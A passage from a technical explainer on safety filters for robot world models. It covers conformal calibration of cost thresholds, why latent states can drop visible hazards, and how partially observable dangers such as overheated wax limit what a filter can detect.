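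Testing on the planner's own states also has a limitation, because it can hide false alarms. The policy in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) samples several actions, discards those that a learned critic scores as unsafe, and executes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. When a robot works this way, a violation after an accepted action reveals a miss, but the tester can't detect false alarms because the robot never executes the discarded actions. In a simulator, the tester can return to the same state and run the rejected action as well.

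### How many violations a test needs

If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance that a head catches all of $n$ independent violations is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a 0.2% base rate and hazard crossings that last 10 steps each, so that a crossing begins every 5,000 steps.

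| Independent violations, none missed | Miss rate is below this with 95% confidence | Steps of recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 100,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 250,000 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 750,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 7.5 million |

A single miss among the 150 violations would raise the bound from 2% to about 3%.

The table counts crossings rather than steps because the steps within a crossing are nearly identical. Counting steps can also make the head look better than it is. If it flags nine of the ten steps inside a hazard but misses the one on which the robot enters, its step-level recall on that crossing is 90%, but a filter that relied on it would have let the robot in.

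Examples of violations are even harder to collect when the agent is safe. Saunders and colleagues trained a Pong agent that ended up with about one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, so collecting 150 catastrophes would take about 15 million observations.

One option is to generate violations in a simulator. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) sampled arrangements of a robot and its surroundings, labeled each one safe or unsafe using the simulator's rule, and rendered images of them, so no robot had to fail to produce the examples. However, these examples depend on how the researchers sampled the arrangements and may look different from the violations a planner runs into.

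### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses held-out violations to choose the threshold, so that the head misses a new violation with at most a chosen probability $\delta$. It doesn't need the head's scores to be correct probabilities. The steps are:

1. Train the head and freeze it.
2. Collect $n$ violations that played no part in the training.
3. Score each one with the head, where a higher score means more dangerous.
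4. Compute $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$, rounding down, and take the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold.
5. Flag any new step whose score is at or above the threshold.

If the new violation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The head misses the violation only if its score is among the lowest $k$, which happens with probability at most $k/(n+1) \le \delta$.

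The method needs $k$ to be at least 1, so $n$ must be at least $1/\delta - 1$. That means at least 49 violations for a miss level of 2% and 499 for 0.2%. With 49 violations at the 2% level, the threshold is the lowest score among them.

These numbers are smaller than those in the rule-of-three table because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all possible calibration sets, so the miss rate for a particular set can exceed the target. With 49 violations and a target of 2%, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2%, and an 8% chance that it exceeds 5%. A tester who sets the threshold at the lowest score needs 149 violations to be 95% confident of a miss rate below 2%.

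In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) applied this method to a simulated ball in a maze. They drew one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded episodes and, for a 2% miss level, set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. In new episodes, one of their filters accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15% of those that were unsafe because of a block whose position changed between episodes. The guarantee covers violations as a whole, so a head can meet it while missing many violations of one kind.

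The method doesn't limit false alarms either, so a filter with a poor cost head can always meet the miss target by refusing nearly every action. The same filter refused 4% of safe actions at a miss level of 20%, 30% at a miss level of 2%, and 67% at 0.2%.

### How planning breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) informally describes exchangeability as a distribution that stays the same across deployment environments and over time.

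Consecutive steps of an episode are not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. Mootz and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one unsafe action per episode, and Seo and colleagues by calibrating on whole trajectories. However, Seo and colleagues calibrated a different quantity, a measure of how unfamiliar a situation is to the world model. Their guarantee limits how often the filter treats familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses violations.

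Planning causes a more serious problem. Suppose the calibration data come from a robot that drove at random and often went straight through the middle of hazards, where the head gives high scores. A planner looking for short routes would clip the edges, where the scores are lower. A threshold that catches 98% of the random robot's violations could miss most of the planner's. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) makes the general point that a controller's choices determine which states it meets, so these differ from the states in the offline data. Each policy update changes the states again, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) concludes that every update violates exchangeability.

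Choosing a policy because it looks safe adds a further bias. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control* that picking the boldest policy with an acceptable estimated risk tends to select policies whose risk is underestimated. The guarantees on calibrated predictions therefore no longer hold when those predictions are used to select a policy.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Prinster and colleagues start from a policy known to be safe, reweight its data by how much more likely the new policy is to take each action, and cap that ratio. This requires explicit action probabilities, which are hard to get from a planner that searches over action sequences. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* instead widens the safety margin in proportion to how much the policy has changed. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left a planner's actions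 for future work.

Nath and colleagues calibrate a latent classifier on held-out images of violations and apply the resulting threshold, with an extra margin for dynamics error, to the latent states that the planner predicts. They also require planned states to stay in a region containing most of the calibration data. This makes exchangeability more plausible but does not ensure it, because the threshold comes from encoded images and the planner applies it to predicted states that it has chosen.

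In one of their tasks, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. The full method stayed safe in 94% of 35 trials. A version with the learned constraint but no margin for dynamics error stayed safe in only 31%, so the learned constraint alone was not enough. In each of the other two tasks, the full method had no violations in 35 trials, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 8%.

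## Can the latent state leave out a hazard that the camera sees?

It can. The encoder keeps whatever helps to lower the training loss. A small hazard that seldom leads to a violation barely affects that loss, so the code may omit it even when it is plainly visible in the image. The cost head then receives the same latent state with the hazard and without it, and no change to the head or its threshold can bring the information back. (Some dangers never appear in the image at all, which is a separate problem.)

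### What each part of the loss gains from keeping a hazard

A hazard that covers 4 × 4 pixels fills 16 of the image's 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%. The cost, image and KL terms in SafeDreamer's loss all affect whether the latent state keeps information about the hazard. The KL terms pull the encoder's code and the dynamics' prediction together.

Perfect cost prediction can lower the loss by at most 0.014 nats per step at a base rate of 0.2%, and by at most 0.2 nats per step at 5%. A nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms.

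The image term is usually much larger. If the decoder treats each number in the image as Gaussian with variance 1, the image term is half the sum of squared errors, plus a constant. The table compares some errors, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Error | Added loss per step, in nats |
|---|---|
| Cost head always predicts a base rate of 0.2% | 0.014 |
| Cost head always predicts a base rate of 5% | 0.2 |
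| Decoder paints floor over a faint 4 × 4 hazard (colours differ by 0.1) | 0.24 |
| Decoder paints floor over a vivid 4 × 4 hazard (colours differ by 0.5) | 6.0 |
| Decoder makes half of the image too bright by 0.02 | 1.2 |

Omitting even the faint hazard from the reconstructed image adds about 17 times as much loss as encoding it can save in the cost term at a base rate of 0.2%. The image term also applies on every step when the hazard is in view, whether or not the robot drives into it. A safer policy therefore weakens the cost term's pressure to keep the hazard in the latent state, but not the image term's.

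The image term in the loss does not distinguish hazards from anything else. Getting the brightness of half the image slightly wrong adds five times as much loss as omitting the faint hazard. If the latent code has too little room for everything, it is likely to omit small and faint objects first.

Recording the hazard also increases the KL divergence when the hazard first comes into view, because the dynamics cannot predict where a new one will appear. A 4 × 4 patch can sit in 3,721 positions in the image, so a code that records the exact position adds at most ln 3,721, or 8.2 nats. The KL term that trains the encoder has a weight of 0.1, which reduces this to about 0.8 nats in the loss. Most of the increase occurs only once, because the dynamics can predict the hazard's later positions from the latent state. The gain in the image term offsets it within four steps, even for the faint hazard.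 A gain of 0.014 nats per step would need 57 steps, but SafeDreamer trains on sequences of 16.

The KL terms may not penalise dynamics that lose the hazard, either. DreamerV3 stops reducing each KL term once it falls below 1 nat, and *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) keeps this rule in a variant that learns without reconstruction. One nat is about 70 times the largest possible gain from predicting costs at a 0.2% base rate. If the dynamics predict the rest of the code well, they can get the violations wrong without any KL penalty.

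*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured a similar imbalance for rewards in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, on simulated robot-arm tasks. The reward loss was about a hundredth of the size of the image loss, which sums the errors over every pixel. The agents needed considerably less data to learn when the reward loss had a weight of 10 or 100 instead of 1.

In one of these tasks, the arm had to pull up a lever. Ma and colleagues trained several models on the same recorded data, so that differences in exploration could not affect the result. The model with the default reward weight had learned that the lever moves whenever the arm does, so it predicted the wrong motion and rewards in an episode where the arm failed to lift the lever. The model with a reward weight of 100 correctly predicted that the lever stayed down, and its latent states allowed more accurate estimates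 of the simulator's true state. These tasks give a reward at almost every step, so a rare cost would probably have even less influence on the latent state.

### What reconstruction adds in SafeDreamer

Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss from SafeDreamer on level 1 of the Goal task. The agent's reward rose more slowly, and its cost did not fall. On level 2, which has more obstacles, they varied the size of the code $z_t$ and found that larger codes reduced cost more.

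They suggest that more precise reconstruction makes the cost head's predictions more accurate. This is consistent with the loss arithmetic, as is the benefit of a larger code, which has more room for small objects. But they measured only the agent's cost, so the link remains a hypothesis.

Removing reconstruction may also have damaged the latent state as a whole. Without a decoder, only the reward, cost and KL terms shape the latent state, and a constant latent state minimizes the KL terms. The slower rise in reward suggests that the model lost information about more than the hazards. Ma and colleagues found a similar effect in DreamerV2, which performed worse and less consistently without the image loss. Both agents need a training signal that carries more information than rewards and costs do, but these experiments do not show that the signal has to be an image.

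### What models keep without a decoder

Several world models replace reconstruction with other training signals, and what they keep depends on the replacement.

MuDreamer predicts rewards, the total future reward from each state, whether the episode continues, and the action the agent has just taken. Burchi and Timofte added batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations, because without it the encoder's output became nearly constant on some tasks. On 20 control tasks with camera images, MuDreamer's average score was 784.7, compared with 739.6 for DreamerV3.

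The difference grew when videos of driving cars replaced the plain backgrounds. MuDreamer then averaged 517.0 and DreamerV3 83.6. In a task where the agent has to swing a small ball into a cup, DreamerV3's score fell from 957.1 with a plain background to 27.9 with videos, while MuDreamer's fell only from 930.8 to 904.5. On other tasks, DreamerV3's reconstructed images showed details of the background but not the agent's own body. A decoder can therefore cause the latent state to leave out a small hazard when the rest of the image is busy.

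MuDreamer kept the ball because the reward depends on it. The reward doesn't depend on a hazard that affects only a rare cost, and MuDreamer has no cost signal. Its results with sparse rewards are mixed. On a task where the agent must swing a pole upright before it earns anything, MuDreamer scored 582.0 with a plain background, where DreamerV3 scored 792.9. With video backgrounds, MuDreamer scored 0.0. On a similar task where the pole starts upright, so rewards arrive from the beginning, it scored 1,000.0 with a plain background and 898.7 with video backgrounds. This suggests that its latent state is worse when rewards are hard to find, though each result comes from only three training runs.

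SPOWL predicts costs without a decoder. When Latyshev and colleagues added one, with decoder weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the agent was no safer and earned much less reward. However, SPOWL's observations are short lists of sensor readings that already include the distances to hazards. Its encoder doesn't have to find a few hazard pixels among thousands of others, so this experiment is weak evidence about agents that use cameras.

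Joint-embedding models train the encoder and the dynamics to agree on the next latent state, with an extra term that stops the encoder from giving every observation the same code. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, proved that such a model can reach the minimum of its loss while discarding information that a controller needs. They considered a system in which the unstable part of the state does not influence the stable part. An encoder that records only the stable part can predict its next latent state perfectly and spread its codes out as the extra term requires, so it can minimize the loss without encoding anything about the part that can run out of control.

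The same argument applies to a hazard that the robot has not touched. The robot moves the same way whether or not the hazard is there, so the model can predict the robot's next position without recording the hazard.

Toso and colleagues address this by training the model to reconstruct a sequence of actions from the latent states before and after it. In a pole-balancing task, this change raised the success of a linear controller built on the latent state from none of ten trials to all ten. Planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials without the change, so the original model had kept at least some of the information.

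For linear systems, perfect reconstruction of the actions provably preserves every direction of the state that actions can reach within the prediction horizon. This guarantee does not cover an obstacle that the robot cannot move. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) gives an example with a triangle on a plain background. When actions could move the triangle but not turn it, images decoded from the latent state showed a round blur in the right place. When actions could also turn it, the images showed a sharp triangle with the correct orientation. A camera mounted on the robot may help, because driving moves obstacles across its image even if they stay still on the floor.

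*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) reports a similar loss of detail on robot-manipulation images. Decoders trained on the frozen latent states of two models, LeWM and SMWM, recovered the general layout but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects. Doubling the decoders' depth from 12 to 24 layers did not remove the errors. This suggests that the details are hard to extract from the latent states, though they may still be present.

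Whether a decoder helps may also depend on how the agent uses the model. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot policy improved more when the world model had a decoder. Earlier work on LeWM found that planning improved without one. The 2026 paper proposes that planners benefit from a compact state with few visual details, while policy learning benefits from a richer one. Neither experiment measured costs, and a hazard may be a detail that is irrelevant to reaching the goal.

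A hazard can also survive the encoder and disappear during prediction. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested this in video world models with a ball that a box covers. From the encoder's output, a simple classifier could always detect the visible ball, even when it was only 4 pixels wide. It could also usually tell that the ball was still in the box after the box had closed over it and moved. From the predictor's output, the same kind of classifier found the ball in only 2% of scenes after about half a second. A test on encoded images would have missed this problem.

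### When a latent state mixes safe and unsafe situations

Information that the encoder drops may not show up in the model's prediction errors. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows this with a pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a 4-metre track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and speed but drops the cart's position. The pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position, so the dynamics can predict the latent state exactly.

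Two simulated runs differed only in the cart's starting position and speed. The latent states were identical throughout, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. No safety check that uses only the latent states and the actions could tell the runs apart, however accurate the dynamics were.

A fiber is the set of real states that the encoder maps to one latent state. If a fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, a cost head has to give them the same score. Comparing the states in a fiber requires the true state, which recorded data usually don't include. Mootz and colleagues, who studied a simulated ball in a maze, therefore introduced a measure that needs only recorded transitions labeled safe or unsafe.

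They group transitions with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. Each cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ unsafe ones, which they call hazards. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose 100 safe transitions fall into three cells. The first cell has 60 safe transitions and no hazards, the second has 30 safe transitions and one hazard, and the third has 10 safe transitions and 20 hazards. The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the 100 safe transitions share a cell with at least one hazard.

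Mootz and colleagues prove that $D_0$ is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, including all the safe transitions in those cells, which make up a share $D_0$ of all safe transitions. A filter that refuses only those cells achieves this minimum.

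The proof applies to filters that make the same decision for every transition in a cell. A trained classifier takes the exact latent state as input and can separate transitions within a cell, so its refusal rate can be lower than the overlap. It still cannot separate two situations with the same latent state and action.

### A maze with a movable block

The experiment used a U-shaped maze with seven open squares. In each episode, a block stood in one of these squares, chosen at random. The encoders received two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity as numbers. Only the images showed where the block was.

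Each action consisted of five pushes. Mootz and colleagues labelled an action as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. They recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions and used 1,600 of them, or 96,000 transitions, for training. They then compared three designs:

- Classifier on a frozen world model: the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to predict hazards from its latent state. The world model is a joint-embedding model with Toso and colleagues' action-reconstruction loss, and it has no decoder.
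- Labels in world-model training: the same world model also learns to predict the safety label. This adds a cross-entropy term with a weight of 1 to its loss.
- Separate safety encoder: a second network learns only from the safety labels and the time the ball needs to brake. The filter uses this network's 20-number latent state, while the planner keeps using the original world model.

The planner was the same in every case, and conformal calibration set each filter's threshold for a 2% miss rate. Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action but different block positions. In each pair, the action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

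| Measure | Classifier on a frozen world model | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs told apart by the filter | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

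The frozen world model's latent states contained almost no information about the block. They were typically about 100,000 times closer together for the two scenes of a pair than for unrelated scenes. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing both in 484 and accepting both in 116.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals that the block did not cut off, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, it reached as many goals, and collisions fell to 7% of episodes. The other two filters reduced collisions further, to 4% and 1%, but they rejected so many actions that the planner often got stuck.

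Overlap predicted the advantage of the separate encoder, but it did not rank the other two designs correctly. Adding labels to world-model training lowered the overlap and raised the refusal rate, but both differences are small, and each of these models came from a single training run.

The overlap also depends on how the researchers divide the data. With 100 groups of latent states and 9 groups of actions, there were 900 cells, averaging about 107 transitions each. Doubling the number of latent groups lowered the overlap to 0.84–0.86 for the frozen model, 0.78–0.81 for the model with added labels and 0.37 for the separate encoder. The separate encoder was best at every setting.

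When hazards are rare, a low overlap may only mean that most cells contain none. In the maze, 16.8% of transitions were hazards, so an average cell held about 18 of them, and almost any poor latent state would have an overlap close to 1. If 0.2% of transitions were hazards, an average cell would hold 0.2 of them, and the overlap would be only about 19% even if hazards were spread at random over cells of equal size.

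Refusal rates also depend on more than what the latent state contains. Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the simulator's full state, including the exact position of the block. It refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the classifier that used the separate encoder's latent state. The full state contained all the relevant information, so the separate encoder must also have put the information in a form that the classifier could use more easily.

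### Why adding labels to the world model changed so little

Mootz and colleagues did not test the cause, but the set-up suggests several reasons.

The labels gave the model only a weak training signal to record the block. The filter on the frozen model accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block but only 1.8% of all hazards, so the block can have caused at most about an eighth of all hazards, or hazards on roughly 2% of transitions. The walls never move, so the ball's position, velocity and action are enough to predict the other hazards. Although hazards were common overall, knowing where the block is could lower the label loss by at most about 0.1 nats per step.

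The other loss terms did not require the latent state to represent the block either. The model could predict the ball's motion and reconstruct the pushes almost entirely from the ball's position and velocity, which it received directly as numbers. It could do well on most transitions while ignoring the image, and the ball could not move the block.

The separate encoder had no other task, so the block accounted for a larger share of the loss it could still reduce. However, it was also a convolutional network instead of a transformer, and it learned to predict braking time as well as labels. These differences may explain part of its advantage, along with keeping the labels apart from the world model.

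A weight of 1 may have been too low. The cart-pole study in *Latent Safety Filters* gave a similar extra term a weight of 10 and got a large effect. The term trained the encoder to keep the cart's position, and the researchers measured how much the true safety margin could vary between states with nearly the same code. With the term, the median of this variation across 30 training runs fell from 0.803 to 0.032. The dynamics error was slightly higher on average, so it would not have shown which encoders were better.

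That encoder had an easier task because it read the true state instead of images and received an exact position at every step, which carries much more information than a label that is almost always 0. The result shows that an extra safety term can change what an encoder keeps, but it does not show that a higher weight would be enough for a rare cost.

SafeDreamer also gives its cost term a weight of 1, so the maze result is a reason not to rely on that term to preserve hazards. But unlike Mootz and colleagues' world model, SafeDreamer has a decoder, so a visible block would add to the image loss on every step until the latent state recorded it. In the camera tasks, SafeDreamer also has no separate position readings that would let it ignore the image. The closest match to the maze experiment is SafeDreamer without its reconstruction loss, which also failed to become safe.

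The maze results also don't show that a separate encoder is the best choice for rare costs. The training data contained about 16,000 hazards in 96,000 transitions. At a base rate of 0.2%, it would contain only 192, and an encoder trained only on safety labels would have little else to learn from. A world model with a decoder could still learn what hazards look like from steps where nothing went wrong.

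A tester can use the scene pairs to check a SafeDreamer model by moving one hazard in the simulator, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the latent state and the predicted cost change. The robot does not have to commit any violations. The tester can repeat the check on imagined rollouts to see whether the dynamics lose a hazard that the encoder has kept.

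## What if the danger does not show before the violation happens?

If the danger doesn't show beforehand, the cost head can only estimate how often similar-looking situations end in a violation. A better encoder could preserve a hazard that is visible in the image, but it can't recover one that the observations never contained. Designers can add a sensor or train the model to infer the hidden quantity from what it does observe. Otherwise, they have to trade missed violations against needless refusals.

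### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied world models for safety filters in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*. Their 2026 revision, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguishes estimation gaps from prediction gaps. Overheated wax is an example of an estimation gap, because wax on a hotplate can be too hot without looking any different to a colour camera. Rice spilling from an opaque bottle is an example of a prediction gap, because the spill is visible, but a camera can't show in advance whether the bottle holds any rice.

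A person can label a spill from video, but the label for overheated wax has to come from another sensor.

### A pan of wax on a hotplate

Kim and colleagues studied an estimation gap using a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and could move only up and down. They recorded 180 remote-controlled trajectories, some safe and some unsafe, and used 140 for training and 40 for testing. A colour camera and an infrared camera filmed the wax. A step counted as a violation if the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. By then, part of the wax had usually melted visibly, so the colour images held some evidence of overheating.

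One world model received only colour images, and another received colour and infrared images. Each had a failure classifier trained on the same infrared-based labels. Kim and colleagues then used imagined rollouts of up to 16 steps to train a value function, which estimates whether a violation is still avoidable, and a fallback policy, which tries to avoid it. The fallback takes over when the value drops to 0.3 or below.

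In the test, the robot's normal policy only held the pan over the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. The filter with infrared did so in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed in 17 of 20.

The colour-only filter usually stepped in early enough, taking over at an average brightness of 0.587, well below the limit, although the timing varied widely. Its fallback policy then failed to lift the pan. Kim and colleagues attribute this failure to the world model's inaccurate predictions of how actions affect temperature. In one imagined rollout, the model correctly predicted that the pan would rise but wrongly predicted that this would cause a violation.

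Their test results, converted here into error rates, fit that explanation.

| Error rate | Colour only | Colour and infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed, current step | 0% | 1% |
| Safe steps flagged, current step | 15% | 0.1% |
| Violations missed, imagined rollouts | 19% | 20% |
| Safe steps flagged, imagined rollouts | 16% | 0.4% |

The two models missed about the same share of violations, but the colour-only model raised far more false alarms. False alarms usually only waste time, but here the ones on the lifted pan made the escape look as dangerous as staying put, so the fallback policy had no basis for choosing it.

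Kim and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the imagined rollouts. The scores are 0.90 for colour only and 0.99 with infrared. They look close because Kim and colleagues treat safe steps as the class to detect. If violations are the class to detect, the same results give 0.50 and 0.87.

Another experiment simulated a vehicle that started at rest on a hot plate and showed a burn in colour images only after it had left the plate. With a filter that used only colour images, the vehicle stayed on the plate and overheated. A vehicle that stays put never looks burnt, so the policy had learned to avoid showing a burn rather than to avoid overheating. With infrared, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

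### Pouring from an opaque bottle

To study the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues used 650 trajectories of a robot arm pouring from an opaque bottle. The bottle was either empty or held rice, which could spill. One world model received only colour images, and the other also received touch-sensor readings.

A separate policy proposed the arm's movements in chunks of 16 actions. The world model predicted the result of each chunk, and the filter took the highest spill probability along the way. If that probability was below a threshold, the arm carried out the first half of the chunk and the process repeated. Otherwise the arm stopped.

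The colour-only model rated a spill as unlikely on more than half of the chunks that caused one. Its probabilities may still have been right, because full and empty bottles look alike and a low score is correct if few such pours cause a spill.

The failure classifier was trained on the same kind of imagined rollouts that it classified in use, so a mismatch between encoded and imagined states is unlikely to explain the misses.

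### Detecting the gap before deployment

Kim and colleagues propose measuring how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which equals the cross-entropy of always predicting the base rate, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the observation. The ratio, called normalised mutual information, is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label.

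To estimate it, they froze the world model's encoder, trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the encoder's output, and calibrated its probabilities. They then used the classifier's cross-entropy on new trajectories in place of $H(Y \mid X)$. An imperfect classifier's cross-entropy is higher than $H(Y \mid X)$, so the resulting estimate is a lower bound.

For the wax, the estimate was 0.221 with colour images and 0.801 with infrared. If 10% of steps are violations, always predicting the base rate gives a loss of 0.325 nats per step. With these estimates, colour images would reduce the loss to 0.253 and infrared images to 0.065.

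The gap between the colour and infrared classifiers looked much smaller in accuracy, which was 0.870 for colour and 0.969 for infrared, even though the colour classifier's balanced accuracy was only 0.626. If 10% of steps were violations, the colour classifier detected about a third of them and wrongly flagged 7% of the safe steps.

The wax estimates come from only four test trajectories, so they are rough. The simulated vehicle, with 400 test trajectories, gave a similar contrast, with 0.182 for colour and 0.909 for infrared. A low value can also mean that the encoder dropped the information or that a linear classifier could not extract it. The measure describes single images, so it leaves out anything the model could infer from earlier ones.

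The test can reveal a gap only if the labels come from a better source than the observations. The wax labels came from the infrared images, which helps explain why infrared scored so well. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), an AI model labels failures by judging from camera images whether the robot has disturbed an object it must avoid. Labels made this way cannot include a danger the camera misses, such as heat. A cost head tested against such labels could score well even while the robot overheated the wax.

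Disagreement between models, a common sign of unreliable predictions, can also fail to reveal missing information. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) trained five networks to predict what a simulated car would observe next. Other vehicles were randomly hidden from the car and appeared as zeros in both the networks' inputs and their targets. The networks therefore made little error on hidden vehicles and largely agreed, even when each vehicle was hidden half the time.

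Haklidir suggests training the networks to predict the full state, including hidden vehicles, but did not test this. That may not be enough, because with plentiful data all five networks would learn the same average position for a hidden vehicle and agree again. SPOWL takes the highest cost that any of its heads predicts, which has the same weakness because well-trained heads give look-alike states about the same score.

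### Why loss weights cannot replace missing information

A larger weight on violations makes the cost head predict them more often. Let $\eta$ be the true probability of a violation given the observations, and suppose the cross-entropy loss multiplies the violation term by $w$. The loss is then smallest at

$$p = \frac{w\eta}{w\eta + 1 - \eta}.$$

If 3 of 100 look-alike steps are violations, no weight on violations lets the head separate them from the 97 safe steps, because all 100 get the same score. The best score is 3% with a weight of 1, 24% with a weight of 10, and 76% with a weight of 100. With a threshold of 0.5, the head misses all 3 violations at the two lower weights and flags all 97 safe steps at the highest.

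The weighted score increases with $\eta$, so weighting leaves the ranking of states unchanged and has the same effect as moving the threshold. *Incremental Robot Learning of New Objects with Fixed Update Time* (2016) gives the same result for classifiers in general, where the weighted rule multiplies each class probability by its weight before comparing them. Weighting can still help a head that has not yet learned what its observations do reveal.

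Kim and colleagues' wax classifier shows this limit in practice. Its loss added the average error on safe steps to the average error on violations, so each class had the same total weight. The best classifier under that loss flags every state whose risk is above the base rate of violations. If 10% of steps are violations, it flags a state with an 11% risk. This is consistent with the colour-only model's results on the current step, where it missed no violations but flagged 15% of safe steps.

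There is also a limit on what any filter can do with the observations it has. Let $A_{\text{safe}}$ be the share of safe cases that it accepts and $A_{\text{unsafe}}$ the share of unsafe cases. For any rule that uses only the observations $x$, including past ones,

$$A_{\text{safe}} - A_{\text{unsafe}} \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P(x \mid \text{safe}) - P(x \mid \text{unsafe})\big|.$$

The right-hand side measures how different safe and unsafe cases look. If they look exactly alike, this difference is zero, so a filter that accepts 12% of unsafe cases can accept at most 12% of safe ones.

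### Training with a sensor that the robot will not have

Kim and colleagues' first remedy uses infrared images only during training. The encoder still receives only colour images, but the decoder must reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. An infrared image gives the model a much richer training signal than a single safe-or-unsafe label.

The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model got better at predicting how actions change the temperature, but its encoder did not extract more information from each image, since its normalised mutual information was 0.15, no better than before. The model learned that lifting the pan makes the wax safer, which it can use without an exact estimate of the wax's temperature. False alarms on the current step fell from 15% to 9% of safe steps.

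The filter still timed its interventions poorly when infrared was available only in training. They were often much too early and their timing varied widely, whereas with infrared as an input they clustered just below the limit. In a kitchen, a robot trained without infrared as an input would protect the wax but often take it off the heat before it had melted.

One reason the model misses the danger may be that it predicts an average. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) analyses world models that learn to predict privileged information, which is available only during training, from ordinary observations. If the observations reveal nothing about that information, the usual decoder learns only its average. Suppose wax with a certain appearance has an infrared brightness of 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The model then predicts 0.7, which is below the limit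 of 0.75, although the wax is too hot half the time. Predicting the average of the 0-or-1 cost itself would avoid this problem, because that average is the probability of a violation, here 50%.

Lambrechts and colleagues add a second encoder that sees the privileged information during training and guides the ordinary one. In principle, this lets the latent state represent hot wax and cool wax as separate possibilities. In tests that measured reward rather than cost, their agent matched or beat both plain Dreamer and the earlier method in all but four environments, and training took about 20% longer.

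The evidence on costs is mixed. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, call accurate cost prediction from partial observations infeasible, so during training they give the cost head privileged information from the simulator, such as the positions of hazards. They also train the camera-based latent state to resemble one that includes this information. On three tasks with walking robots, PIGDreamer's average reward was 10.7, compared with 4.5 for SafeDreamer, but its average cost was slightly higher, at 4.6 versus 4.2. On a button-pressing task with moving objects, it did no better than SafeDreamer, and keeping the privileged information at run time did not help.

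Huang, Wang and colleagues also argue that an agent without privileged information underestimates future risk. Their proof compares the highest total reward or cost an agent could reach with and without knowing the true state, but a safe agent tries to keep its cost low. Suppose a hidden hazard is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the robot must pass on one side. If the robot were trying to hit the hazard, not knowing the position would lower its average cost from 1 to 0.5, as the proof predicts. But if it is trying to avoid the hazard, not knowing the position raises its average cost from 0 to 0.5. Missing information makes the risk estimate less specific, but does not by itself make it too low.

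### Setting a stricter threshold

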